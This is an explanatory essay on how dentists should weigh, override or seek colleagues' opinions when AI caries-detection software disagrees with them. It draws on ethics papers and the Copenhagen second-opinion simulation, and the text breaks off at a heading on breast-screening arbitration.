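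| Chance the mark is right beforehand | R needed to bring it below 50% |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |

The 65% figure already accounts for the dentist having looked and seen nothing, so an override needs a reason other than "I can't see it". The 50% line applies only to what to believe, and treatment still depends on the treatment thresholds.

### Stronger reasons

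An artefact, a false feature that comes from the imaging itself, can be a very strong reason to override. Filters that sharpen digital X-rays can leave a dark halo around a metal filling, and the halo can resemble decay at the filling's edge. If the AI has marked a shadow there, the dentist can look at the unsharpened image. Real decay should still be visible in it, so if the shadow disappears, R is large.

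A clinical test can also contradict the software's finding. Suppose the software marks a dark area at the root tip of a lower premolar as a sign of infection. The small opening where a nerve leaves the jaw can look the same. Infection at a root tip usually follows the death of the tissue inside the tooth, so the dentist touches the tooth with something cold to see if it responds. If 85% of healthy teeth and 15% of infected ones respond normally (illustrative figures), a normal response has an R of 5.7. That lowers a 65% chance of infection to 25%, which is a good reason to hold off on a root canal. If the chance had been 95% before the test, it would still be 77% afterward, and the dentist would need more evidence before overriding the software.

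The test has to check for the same thing the AI reported. A dentist can put a small elastic ring between two molars for a few days to open a gap, then look directly at the surface the AI marked. If the surface is unbroken, there is no cavity and usually no need for a filling. But early decay can lie beneath an unbroken surface, so the AI may have been right about the decay even though the dentist is right not to fill it.

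Sometimes the patient is unlike those the developers designed the tool for. The EU certification of Pearl's Second Opinion covers permanent teeth in patients aged 12 and over, according to DrBicuspid's *Pearl's Second Opinion gets EU MDR certification*. A mark on a seven-year-old's baby molar falls outside that range, so it is weaker evidence of decay, though it may still be correct. In the worked example, the AI's mark multiplied the odds of decay by 55. If it multiplied them by only a tenth as much in baby teeth, a surface the dentist judged healthy would have about a 16% chance of decay instead of 65%. That is too low for drilling but above the 10% threshold used earlier for monitoring.

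Unlike these reasons, a patient's refusal does not depend on R. An adult who understands the risks can decline a filling however accurate the AI is. Refusal is the most decisive reason to override a treatment suggestion, but it does not justify rejecting the AI's finding, which still affects how soon to take the next X-ray. Pozzi and colleagues argue that when clinician and AI agree on the evidence but differ on treatment, the clinician takes on duties of monitoring and transparency, including telling the patient about the diagnosis.

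### Weaker reasons

A bare feeling that the AI is wrong is a weak reason to override it, though people disagree about how weak. A dentist may look at a molar the AI has outlined and think only that this doesn't seem like a mouth with decay. Bjerring and Busch allow that a clinician's know-how might excuse departing from a superior system, but they expect the clinician to justify doing so. Pozzi and colleagues think this undervalues tacit knowledge, the "gut feeling" trained by years of seeing patients. An experienced dentist may well notice something real before being able to name it. But nobody knows the R of a feeling until someone checks how often such feelings are right, and the feeling may only repeat the dentist's first impression of the X-ray, which the 65% already includes. The feeling is therefore a better reason to do another test than to override the AI immediately.

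One remembered error by the tool, such as last week's false alarm on the dark band at the neck of a tooth, is an even weaker reason to override. If 65% of an AI's lone marks are right, there is an 88% chance of at least one mistake in any five of them, so nearly every regular user will have an error to remember. The dentist would remember that error whether today's mark is right or wrong, so its R is 1. The memory becomes useful when today's mark resembles the earlier mistake, for example by lying on the same kind of dark band.

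A full appointment book is a reason to postpone treatment, but it has no bearing on whether the tooth is decayed. If a dentist postpones treatment for this reason and records the decision as disagreement with the AI, the record will mislead anyone who later uses it to judge the software.

### Overrides as data

Clinicians often override software. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, the warnings that prescribing software displays, depending on the study. Many of those overrides may have been reflex clicks by clinicians who had stopped reading the warnings, so the figures are a poor guide to considered disagreement with dental AI. Singh and colleagues, who work at the company Altitude, want developers to treat each override as information about which of two actions a clinician thinks is better, whereas people usually treat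 high override rates as evidence that the alerts are bad.

Chatbot developers already use comparisons like this when they ask people to choose between two answers and train the model towards the preferred one. Singh and colleagues add the clinician's skill to the calculation. In simplified form:

probability of an override = 1/(1 + e^(−βd))

Here d is how much better the clinician's alternative is than the AI's recommendation, and β rises with the clinician's skill at that particular task. If the alternative is either one unit better or one unit worse, an override multiplies the odds that it is better by about 20 when the dentist is highly skilled (β = 3), but by only 1.6 when the dentist is a beginner (β = 0.5). An acceptance can be just as uninformative as a beginner's override. One of Singh and colleagues' hypothetical clinicians accepts 95% of recommendations, so another acceptance from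 that clinician is almost no evidence about whether the AI was right.

They sort overrides into five types, using examples from chronic illnesses such as heart failure. The table gives dental equivalents.

| Type | Dental example | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The AI suggests monitoring, but the patient has told the dentist they have stopped using fluoride toothpaste | The software lacks relevant information |
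| Judgment | The dentist thinks the marked shadow comes from overlapping teeth | The AI may have made a mistake |
| Workflow | The dentist agrees with the filling but has no time for it today | Nothing about accuracy |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a specialist's approval before removing a wisdom tooth | The software does not account for a local rule |
| Capability | The dentist has never used the resin that seals early decay without drilling | Dentists may need training |

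Confusing these types of override can make a tool worse. Singh and colleagues imagine 35 of 50 primary care doctors rejecting a suitable drug because they are unsure how to start it. A system that treated those rejections as evidence against the drug would stop recommending it, a failure they call suppression bias. Dental software that learned this way could stop suggesting the resin because few dentists had practised with it. Clinicians rarely state which type an override is, so the developer has to infer it unless the dentist notes a reason.

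Even a judgment override doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. In the 10% example, the AI makes 640 marks, of which 90 (14%) are false alarms. If the dentist rejects the 237 marks they disagree with, the override rate is 37%. A developer who counted every override as a false alarm would therefore overestimate the false alarm rate by more than a factor of two. Training the software to match those overrides would also train it to leave real lesions unmarked, because 154 of the rejected marks are correct.

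Auditors have to find out who was right, which is harder after an override. When a dentist follows a mark and drills, the open tooth shows whether there was decay. After an override the tooth stays closed, so the best evidence is often a later X-ray. If the lesion has grown, the AI was probably right, but it may have been right even if the lesion hasn't grown, because better brushing or fluoride can stop real decay. A fairer audit would have experts review a sample of overridden and accepted marks without telling them which were which. It could also reveal a specific weakness for the developer to fix, for example if a practice's overrides cluster around metal fillings and the reviewers mostly side with the dentists there.

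A single practice will learn slowly from its own overrides. If reviewers agree with the dentist in 14 of 20 cases, the dentist's true success rate could be from about 46% to 88%, so the dentist's overrides may be no better than chance. Practices that pooled their records would get a clearer answer sooner, provided they used the same version of the software. Singh and colleagues have not yet reported whether their method of learning from overrides improves recommendations. They developed it for chronic illnesses, where a clinician sees the same patients repeatedly and blood pressure or hospital admissions show results within months. Early decay can take years to grow, so it would take much longer to find out whether a dentist's override was a good decision.

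## Whether a disagreement should oblige the dentist to ask a colleague

A dentist usually decides alone whether to follow or override the AI. Some ethicists think a clinician who disagrees with an AI system should be obliged to ask another person before deciding. Their arguments are mostly about doctors, so it helps to apply them to two dental cases.

In the enamel case, the AI marks early decay on a bitewing where the dentist sees a healthy surface. The patient has no symptoms and can come back in six months. In the abscess case, a patient arrives late on a Friday with a fever and a swollen cheek. The AI marks a dark area at the root tip of the lower first molar, but the dentist's tests point to the second molar as the source. The infection could spread if the dentist waits until Monday, but opening the wrong tooth would damage it and leave the cause untreated.

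### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, proposed the rule of disagreement. When an autonomous AI system's diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge, the physician must ask another physician for an opinion. When the two agree, the physician can go ahead. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, a critical commentary, break the argument for the rule into three premises:

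1. A clinician whose diagnosis meets with disagreement has to justify keeping it or giving it up.
2. When a human colleague disagrees, the two can exchange reasons until the clinician in charge has a justified answer.
3. An AI system is too opaque for such an exchange.

Kempt and Nagel conclude that a conflict with an AI needs another human to resolve it.

The first premise draws on a philosophical debate about disagreement between epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Kempt and Nagel adopt the equal-weight view, which holds that a peer's opinion deserves as much weight as one's own. Suppose two dentists, both as accurate as the general dentists in Amsterdam, read the same surface in a population with 10% decay. The first finds decay and the second doesn't. The chance of decay would be 50% given only the first dentist's finding and 3% given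 only the second's. Averaging the two gives 27%, and the odds formula gives 23%. Either way, the first dentist should become much less sure that there is decay.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly rejects the equal-weight view. He argues that the original evidence still counts, so a dentist who has read a clear shadow correctly need not move halfway towards the opinion of a colleague who overlooked it. He may be right, but each dentist will probably believe that their own reading is correct.

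Kempt and Nagel doubt that an AI is a peer, because it has no reasons to share. They still think its accuracy obliges the physician to take its answer seriously, so the physician has to weigh evidence they can't question. Doctors already face this problem. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, the endocrinologist has to document and justify not taking a biopsy. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, cites a 2024 policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US bodies that license doctors. The policy holds physicians responsible for justifying their decisions even when they can't explain how an AI reached its recommendation.

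Some tools show which features of an image most affected an AI's output, but Kempt and Nagel argue that the physician has to read reasons into that display using their own assumptions, so it is extra evidence and not an independent check. Adjusting the software doesn't help either, because a dentist who raised the cut-off until the outline disappeared would have learned nothing about the tooth.

Kempt and Nagel also compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with a physician's diagnosis and then dies before they can discuss it. They argue that the physician could not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. But if the colleague had left detailed notes, a physician who checked them against the patient and found them convincing could surely act on them. The lack of reasons therefore seems to matter more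 than the colleague's inability to take responsibility, especially since Kempt and Nagel accept that legal responsibility mostly stays with the physician in charge, even after a second opinion.

They limit the rule to systems that can make their own diagnosis. A program that only outlines possible decay might fall outside it, although a label reading "decay" works much like a diagnosis. They also make an exception for places with no doctors, where getting some care matters more than a clear line of responsibility. As worded, the rule has no exception for emergencies, so in the abscess case a dentist alone in the building would have to find a colleague before choosing between the two teeth.

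### When the dentist looks at the AI's answer first

The rule works only if the clinician forms an opinion before seeing the AI's. In their plain-language summary, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel worry that physicians will instead start from the AI's diagnosis and work backwards to one that fits it. They would then have no disagreement to report, and the rule would not require them to ask a colleague.

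The rule itself gives a busy dentist a reason to agree with the software, because only disagreement requires finding a colleague. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) add another incentive in a later paper, *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, suggesting that a physician who turns out to be wrong may deserve less blame if the AI had agreed. They also expect pressure on physicians to let the machine go first.

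Kempt and Nagel propose two remedies, professional ethics and software that responds only after the physician has given a diagnosis. The second is more dependable, but it rules out concurrent-reading software such as Overjet's, which shows its marks from the start.

### Whether agreement needs a colleague too

Jongsma and Sand object that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. Two clinicians may reach the same answer for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they can't tell which until they compare their reasoning. A clinician can't make that comparison with an opaque AI. Jongsma and Sand argue that if opacity makes another clinician necessary when the AI disagrees, it also does so when the AI agrees. Clinicians would then have to consult a colleague in every case, and the AI would slow diagnosis down.

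Agreement between a clinician and an AI can mislead. In their 2026 paper, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma cite work on "false confirmation", in which both are wrong and the AI's answer strengthens the clinician's mistake. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study, found that cardiologists would trust an AI system if it confirmed their own view. The Amsterdam dentists became more confident in their wrong grades as well as their right ones once they could see the AI's marks.

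But a colleague is far more likely to find a mistake when the dentist and the AI disagree than when they agree. In the earlier example with 10% decay, they disagree about 1,274 of 10,000 surfaces, and the dentist is wrong about 867 of those, or 68%. They agree about the other 8,726 and are both wrong about 133, or one in 66. If they tend to overlook the same lesions, as in the earlier variation on that example, the figure is about one in 42. A dentist needs a reason for a diagnosis whether or not the AI agrees, as Jongsma and Sand maintain, but that doesn't make a colleague as useful after an agreement as after a disagreement.

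In 713 of those 867 errors, the dentist wrongly finds decay on a surface that the AI leaves unmarked, and in the other 154 the dentist misses a lesion that the AI marks. A practice that asked for a second opinion only when the AI marked a lesion the dentist had not would therefore miss most of these errors, including the ones most likely to end in a needless filling.

The worry about efficiency is harder to answer. The bitewings in the Cyprus study showed about 15 tooth surfaces each. If disagreements affected 13% of surfaces at random, 88% of bitewings would have at least one. The actual figure would probably be lower because disagreements are likely to cluster in blurred images and badly decayed mouths. Even so, the rule could send a large share of routine X-rays to a colleague.

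Kempt and Nagel have breast screening in mind. In Germany, a second expert must already check the first physician's diagnosis, so an AI that took over the routine confirmations would save work. A dentist usually reads a bitewing alone, so having to ask a colleague adds work. In their introduction, Kempt and Nagel call for a second human opinion only when the AI's answer deviates "too far" from the physician's. That would limit the extra work, but they don't say how far is too far. In dentistry, a sensible threshold would be a difference that changes the treatment.

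### Whether colleagues really exchange reasons

Another commentary on *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* asks whether physicians who request a second opinion actually exchange reasons. The question applies to dentists too. A dentist who sends a colleague a bitewing with the message "decay or not?" and gets back "no" has received an opinion without reasons. If the dentist accepts that opinion because the colleague is usually right, the AI's record should count in its favour too.

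Kempt and Nagel resist this because they regard a track record as a general argument that does not apply to a specific disagreement. That seems mistaken, at least as a view about what to believe, since the 65% chance that this mark is real is based largely on such a record. A better defence of the rule would be that it should require a proper discussion, in which the colleague examines the image or the patient and explains their answer.

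Even a colleague's yes or no, without reasons, has some value. Suppose a colleague as accurate as the first dentist reads the disputed surface without knowing what anyone else found, and makes independent errors. If the colleague also sees decay, the chance that the AI's mark is real rises from 65% to 94%. If the colleague sees none, the chance falls to 36%.

In the enamel case, the dentist would monitor the surface whatever the colleague found, because both figures are above the 10% threshold used earlier for monitoring and early enamel decay rarely calls for drilling. Asking would take the colleague's time without helping the patient. In the abscess case, however, the colleague's answer could determine which tooth the dentist opens.

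Letting a colleague break the tie can also do harm if the AI is better than both dentists. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm can outperform physicians only by conflicting with their judgment. If two dentists trained in the same way overlook the same kind of lesion, they will outvote the AI where its correct answer was most useful. Their agreement would also look like strong confirmation that no lesion is there. The colleague's opinion therefore works better as further evidence than as a deciding vote.

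### Disagreements the clinician can understand

In their later paper, Kempt and colleagues first ask what caused the conflict. They imagine a doctor using AI to help diagnose breast cancer in three patients. For one patient, the doctor has copied an earlier treatment down wrongly. For another, the system has misread the images and reports late-stage cancer in someone who feels well. Both are plain errors, and the remedy is to find and correct them. For the third patient, the system detects early cancer where the doctor sees none, but the doctor can understand how it reached that result. Kempt and colleagues call this a meaningful disagreement.

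Simple errors are worth ruling out before the dentist calls anyone. In the abscess case, the dentist can check in seconds whether somebody loaded the X-ray the wrong way round, which can make dental software number the teeth wrongly.

Kempt and colleagues set a looser requirement than the rule of disagreement. In a meaningful disagreement, they let the physician break the tie, which they call the physician's "prerogative to be wrong". The physician still needs adequate reasons for rejecting a reasonable AI diagnosis, as they would for rejecting a colleague's. Accepting full responsibility for the outcome is not enough, because being in charge doesn't justify ignoring evidence. A dentist in the enamel case could meet this standard by explaining why the marked shadow looks like an overlap and planning another X-ray.

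Clinicians, however, may be poor judges of their own reasons. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who rejected a differing AI answer reached the right diagnosis only 31.7% of the time. The standard is also hard to apply when an AI detects something no human can see, because the clinician has no visible evidence to examine. Kempt and colleagues allow for this when a physician has deliberately ordered an analysis that goes beyond human perception and should therefore expect surprising results. The case of decay-detection software is less clear, because dentists use it both to catch what they overlooked and to find what they can't see.

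### Identifying the kind of disagreement first

Pozzi and colleagues reject any single response to disagreement, and the lung-clot case described earlier shows why. In this imagined case, Dr Parker disagrees with an AI system that has been in routine use for more than five years and recommends treatments about as well as clinicians do. Untreated lung clots can kill up to 30% of patients, but small ones like this patient's may not need treatment, and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. The patient is stable and, because of past bad experiences, worries about bleeding on blood thinners. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr Parker recommends monitoring.

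Deferring to the system would treat it as an epistemic authority, a source whose word replaces other evidence instead of adding to it. Pozzi and colleagues think AI output rarely deserves that status, because it usually has to be weighed with information the system may not have, such as the patient's fears. They also object to unconditional overriding, so they don't want to give the doctor that status either.

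Opponents of requiring a colleague's opinion raise several objections. Finding a colleague could delay urgent treatment. The colleague might recommend a third option, such as a drug that dissolves clots, leaving three opinions to reconcile instead of two. The rule also seems to depend on the second doctor being free of the first one's limitations. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in cancer care, supports this last objection, reporting that panels of specialists vary in their decisions and can suffer from time pressure and bias. But it also describes panels that overruled AI for good reasons, such as other illnesses or earlier side effects that the AI had no information about.

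The lung-clot case is not quite a fair test of the rule of disagreement, because Kempt and Nagel wrote the rule for diagnoses, and Dr Parker and the AI agree that there is a clot. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the rule to treatment. Their objection about delay is also stronger the longer a consultation takes. In the abscess case, a video call might take ten minutes, while an appointment with a specialist might take a week.

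The dentist may not have to settle the whole disagreement at once. If pus has collected under the gum, the dentist can often drain it through a small cut without knowing which tooth is responsible, then choose the tooth to treat after a colleague has looked. If the swelling threatens the patient's breathing or swallowing, the patient needs a hospital immediately, regardless of what the AI system marked.

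Pozzi and colleagues want clinicians to first work out what the disagreement is about. It may concern the evidence each side has, the weight each gives it, or the values behind the decision. The table adds dental examples and suggestions for what a colleague could contribute.

| Source of disagreement | Lung-clot case | Dental example | What a colleague could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable, while the AI relies mainly on the scan | The dentist has tested the teeth with cold, while the software has only an X-ray | A repeat of the test |
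| Weight | How much the earlier bleeding should count against treatment | How much ten years without decay should count against filling a lesion in the outer dentine | Experience of how such lesions develop |
| Values | Whether to guard more against a clot or against bleeding | Whether to risk a needless filling now or a larger one later | Little, because the patient's wishes matter most |

The enamel case fits this scheme awkwardly, because the dentist and the software have the same image and differ over what it shows. Still, Pozzi and colleagues' list of possible responses covers it. A clinician can reconsider, move partway towards the AI's answer, collect more evidence, repeat a test, postpone treatment or refer the patient. Cardiologists in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* gave similar answers when asked what they would do if an AI contradicted them about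 heart disease. Many would ask a colleague, but the most common response was to order more investigations, which for the enamel lesion means the next bitewing.

A clinician may struggle to identify the kind of disagreement without knowing what the AI's answer is based on. Pozzi and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that the more types of evidence a system can use, the harder it is to see which ones mattered. Another weakness is that the dentist, who is a party to the disagreement, decides which kind it is. A dentist who dislikes being contradicted could call any disagreement a matter of values and carry on as planned.

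Pozzi and colleagues conclude that a standard protocol for every type of disagreement would be undesirable. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, an article on medical law, calls for a structured way of handling such conflicts, although it expects the right method to depend on the clinical context. It notes that a second physician brings expertise and a sense of context but uses scarce resources and may add subjectivity. The two positions are closer than they look, since a procedure can first identify the type of disagreement and then set different steps for each.

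Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* leaves open which disagreements need resolving. The two dental cases suggest that a dentist has a strong duty to ask a colleague when the answer could change an irreversible step, that step can safely wait, and the colleague can judge the disputed point. The enamel lesion doesn't meet this test, because the dentist will monitor it anyway. Opening a molar in the abscess case does, if a colleague is available in time. If nobody is, the dentist should do whatever is safe under both diagnoses and treat the more likely tooth only if waiting is more dangerous than treating the wrong one.

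### If the AI can give its reasons

Kempt and Nagel wrote before ChatGPT appeared. A language model can now cite evidence for a diagnosis and answer a dentist's objections, which seems to undermine the premise that an AI cannot exchange reasons.

A language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Kempt and Nagel don't require that of human medical experts, who, they point out, justify a diagnosis by citing evidence and theories without tracing their own mental processes. By that standard, a chatbot gives a relevant reason when it supports its choice of the first molar by citing the tooth's lack of response to cold. The dentist can repeat the test in a minute. If the tooth still doesn't respond, the dentist has a reason of their own and can explain it to the patient.

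People may accept an AI's reasons without checking them. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the errors that researchers planted in the trial of 44 AI-trained doctors mentioned earlier. The patient had drooping eyelids and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited a muscle test that the doctors had never received. Doctors with access to flawed advice on three of the six cases averaged 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with accurate advice throughout. Because the researchers wrote the errors, the trial can't measure how often real systems invent evidence, but it suggests that even trained doctors can be misled by advice that comes with reasons.

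Showing where the AI looked may not solve the problem. Bihorac also describes a 2023 study in which biased AI predictions lowered the accuracy of 457 US clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used did little to restore it. Dental outlines have the same limitation. In the enamel case, the outline already shows the dentist where to look, and a written description of a faint shadow there doesn't help if the dentist still can't see one.

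An exchange of reasons also requires both sides to change their answers when given good reasons and keep them when given bad ones, which some of the models Lopez and colleagues tested failed to do. *In AI we trust?*, a commentary on AI as a medical consultant, adds that the output may change with the wording of the question. A dentist who gets a chatbot to agree has therefore not necessarily resolved the disagreement.

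Human colleagues can give poor reasons too, but their mistakes may be easier to spot. A surgeon in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said that a junior doctor's error usually shows in a missed question, a skipped examination or an uncertain voice, whereas an AI may be wrong with complete confidence. A colleague can also examine the patient, and may notice that the first dentist tested the wrong tooth. A chatbot that has only the first dentist's notes would base its reasons on that mistake.

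## Tests of second opinions triggered by disagreement with the AI

The ethical case for a duty to consult assumes that a second opinion improves the final answer. In *AI-initiated second opinions* (2024), Tudor Dascalu and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen tested this for one difficult dental prediction. They collected predictions from dental students, then simulated having a second student settle every disagreement between the first student and an AI. The second opinions made the students more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still.

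### The Copenhagen protocol

Deep decay can reach almost to the pulp, the soft tissue inside a tooth that contains its nerve and blood vessels. A dentist removing the decay may break through into the pulp, and the tooth may then need a root canal. A dentist who expects this can plan a different treatment, so it helps to predict it from the X-ray. The protocol has four steps:

1. A dentist predicts whether removing the decay will expose the pulp.
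2. An AI makes the same prediction in the background, and nobody sees its answer.
3. If the two answers match, the dentist's answer stands.
4. If they differ, a second dentist makes a prediction, which becomes the final answer.

Dascalu and colleagues hid the AI's answer partly because showing it to students in an earlier experiment had not significantly improved their accuracy.

The X-rays came from 290 adults in an earlier trial at six centres. In that trial, 148 were randomly assigned to have all the decay removed in one visit and 142 to stepwise removal, in which the dentist leaves some soft decay near the pulp, seals the tooth, and finishes removing the decay 8 to 12 weeks later. The pulp was exposed in about 23% of the teeth. Because dentists had treated every tooth, the researchers knew whether the pulp had been exposed, which is a better reference standard than the expert readings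 used in most decay studies.

Twenty-five students in their fourth or fifth year made 3,624 predictions, about 145 each, spending around 12 seconds on each patient. They agreed with the AI 2,539 times and disagreed 1,085 times, so the protocol would send 30% of predictions to a colleague. For each disagreement, the researchers picked another student at random and used that student's answer for the same patient. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of the 25 students.

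They scored the answers by averaging two F1 scores, one for exposed teeth and one for unexposed teeth. Someone who never predicted exposure would be right about 77% of the time but score only about 0.44.

| Who decides | Average F1 score | Student readings per case |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 0.586 | 1 |
| Majority vote of three students | 0.608 | 3 |
| One student, plus a second if the AI disagrees | 0.645 | 1.3 |
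| The AI alone | 0.71 | 0 |

With second opinions, the average student also did better than the two experienced dentists whose scores the study reports (0.595 and 0.598), although those dentists worked alone.

The protocol changes nothing when the student and the AI agree, so all of the improvement came from the disagreements. The students scored 0.725 where they agreed with the AI and about 0.29 where they disagreed, and second opinions raised the score on disagreements to 0.468. Because there are only two possible answers, either the student or the AI must be right in each disagreement. A score of 0.29 implies that the students were right in roughly 30% to 40% of the disagreements and the AI in the other 60% to 70%.

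### Why the AI alone scored higher

The abstract of *AI-initiated second opinions* reports that the students' average score rose from 0.586 to 0.645 with second opinions, but it omits the AI's own score of 0.71. None of the 25 students reached that score even with second opinions, and the individual results show that the best student averaged 0.702. Anyone who adopted the AI's answer every time would have been more accurate in this test than the students who used the protocol.

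The protocol works like a majority vote between two dentists and the AI, although nobody sees the AI's vote. If the first dentist and the AI agree, they already have a majority and the case is closed. If they disagree, the second dentist has the deciding vote. The protocol did better than a majority vote of three students because it replaces one student with the AI, which was more accurate. It did worse than the AI alone because two students who were both wrong could outvote the AI.

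Whether the two dentists improve on the AI depends on how good they are. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, each dentist is right with probability d, and their errors are independent. The dentists rescue a case when the AI is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − a) × d². They spoil one when the AI is right and both of them are wrong, which has probability a × (1 − d)². The vote therefore beats the AI alone if:

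(d/(1 − d))² > a/(1 − a)

An AI that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 of being right. For two dentists who agree with each other to outweigh it, each needs odds better than 3 to 1, which means being right more than 75% of the time. If the two dentists tend to make the same mistakes, they need to be more accurate than that.

In the earlier bitewing example with 10% decay, the dentist classifies 90.0% of surfaces correctly and the AI 94.6%. If a second dentist of the same ability settles their disagreements, accuracy rises to 96.7%. The protocol can therefore be more accurate than the AI alone when the dentists are nearly as accurate as the AI and make different mistakes.

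Dascalu and colleagues also simulated better and worse AIs. With a perfect AI, the protocol would call in a second student only when the first was wrong, but the average score would reach just 0.729 because the second student often repeated the mistake. They also tried an AI with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on exposed and unexposed teeth) of 0.6, which was below the students' own 0.621. All students except some outliers still scored above the original average of 0.586.

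The best argument for the protocol over simply following the AI is that a practice might still benefit from using a poor AI to trigger second opinions, whereas deferring to that AI would make its dentists worse. The AI may also do less well elsewhere, since the score of 0.71 comes from patients in a single trial, and people had to draw a box around each tooth and mark the decay and the pulp so that software could measure the distance between them.

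### What the simulation left out

The second students answered without knowing that anyone disagreed. A real colleague would usually know, because disagreement would be the only reason to ask. The request would also show the first dentist what the AI had predicted. If a dentist predicts exposure and the software requests a second opinion, the AI must have predicted no exposure. To keep the AI's answer hidden, the software would also have to send colleagues some cases where the dentist and the AI agreed, which would take more time.

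No student examined a patient or discussed a case with the other reader, and none of the predictions affected anyone's treatment. The experiment therefore can't show whether patients would keep more healthy pulps. Students may also gain more from a second opinion than experienced dentists would. The weakest student's score rose from 0.476 to 0.608, but the strongest student's rose only from 0.670 to 0.686.

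The treatments in the original trial are also out of date. Dascalu and colleagues note that the preferred treatment is now to remove only some of the decay and permanently seal the tooth in one visit. Neither group in the trial had that treatment, which makes exposure less likely.

For use in practice, the researchers envisage a less rigid system. The dentist would enter a treatment plan, and if the AI disagreed, the software would share the case with a network of dentists. The first to respond would recommend a plan to the original dentist, who would make the final decision. In the simulation, the second answer always replaced the first. Dentists would therefore gain less than the simulated students did if they ignored good second opinions, and more if they recognised and rejected bad ones.

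No dental trial since 2024 appears to have tested, with real patients, asking a colleague when the dentist and the AI disagree. Such a trial would need to include a range of dentists, because the same AI disagrees with different people in different ways. *Deep Learning-Based Dental Caries Diagnosis on Panoramic Radiographies* compared an AI with three human observers. For decay between teeth, the AI's disagreements with two of them were significantly more often in one direction, while its disagreements with the third were not significantly imbalanced. A second-opinion protocol might therefore mostly catch missed lesions for one dentist and false alarms for another.

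### When a consultation is worth its cost

A consultation can correct a mistake, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. It is worth having if:

(chance of correcting an error − chance of introducing one) × harm of an error > cost of the consultation

The drawbacks of a second opinion include the colleague's time and any harm from the delay. The Copenhagen study gives rough figures for the chances that a second opinion will switch the treatment correctly or incorrectly. Second opinions changed the first student's answer in 43.5% of cases. Among cases where an expected exposure would affect the treatment, they switched the treatment correctly in 24.9% and incorrectly in 4.9%.

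Suppose a consultation about deep decay has a 25% chance of correcting an error and a 5% chance of introducing one, and that it costs $50 of a colleague's time. It reduces the chance of an error by 20 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if an error does more than $250 of harm. If the wrong choice between one visit and two costs the patient about $150 in time and fees, the expected benefit is $30 and the consultation isn't worth it. When the dentist is about to remove a pulp that might be healthy, and the wrong choice would do $1,000 of harm, the expected benefit is $200 and the dentist should ask. The dollar amounts are only illustrative, but two equally uncertain cases can call for different decisions when an error would do more harm in one than in the other.

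The bitewing example shows roughly how the two chances depend on whether the dentist or the AI flagged the surface. The table assumes that the colleague is as accurate as the dentist, makes independent errors and has the final say.

| Who flags the surface | Colleague corrects an error | Colleague introduces an error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the dentist | 63% | 9% | +54 points |
| Only the AI | 47% | 3% | +44 points |
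| Both | 2% | 28% | −26 points |
| Neither | 1% | 8% | −7 points |

A colleague consulted after the dentist and the AI disagree is far more likely to help than to do harm. Giving a colleague the final say when the two agree makes things worse, because their answer was probably right and the colleague sometimes errs. The gains in the first two rows would shrink if the colleague tended to make the same mistakes as the dentist.

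### One colleague, a majority vote or a panel

Asking one colleague takes little effort, but the result depends on who answers. The Copenhagen students' individual scores ranged from 0.476 to 0.670, so a strong student could easily be paired with a weak second reader. Each student still gained on average, because the AI had already flagged the cases where the first answer was doubtful.

A majority vote depends less on any one person. But in Copenhagen it pulled everyone towards the group average, which helped the weaker students and lowered the scores of five of the better ones, one of them from 0.632 to 0.603. Voting also takes much more time. In the bitewing example, if three dentists read all 10,000 surfaces and vote, they are right 96.5% of the time. The Copenhagen protocol does about as well (96.7%) with 11,274 readings instead of 30,000. Even if the third dentist read only the surfaces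 on which the first two differed, voting would take about 21,700 readings.

A panel that discusses a case instead of just voting can use evidence that only one member noticed. If two dentists see decay and a third, who would be outvoted, has noticed that the shadow has looked the same for five years, the other two can look at the old X-rays and change their minds. But a confident member can also talk the others out of a correct answer, so discussion isn't necessarily better than a vote. No dental study has compared the two in disagreements with AI. The closest evidence comes from breast screening, which already has a system for resolving disagreements between readers.

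### Arbitration in breast screening

Studies of AI in UK and German breast cancer screening show what happens when human panels settle disagreements with the AI, though the panel members are specialists looking for a much more dangerous disease than tooth decay. In the UK, two specialists normally read each mammogram, a breast X-ray, and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Some centres send cases to arbitration only if the two disagree, while others send every proposed recall. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a similar system in Germany, where both readers discuss a case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference if either finds it suspicious.

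#### Replacing one reader

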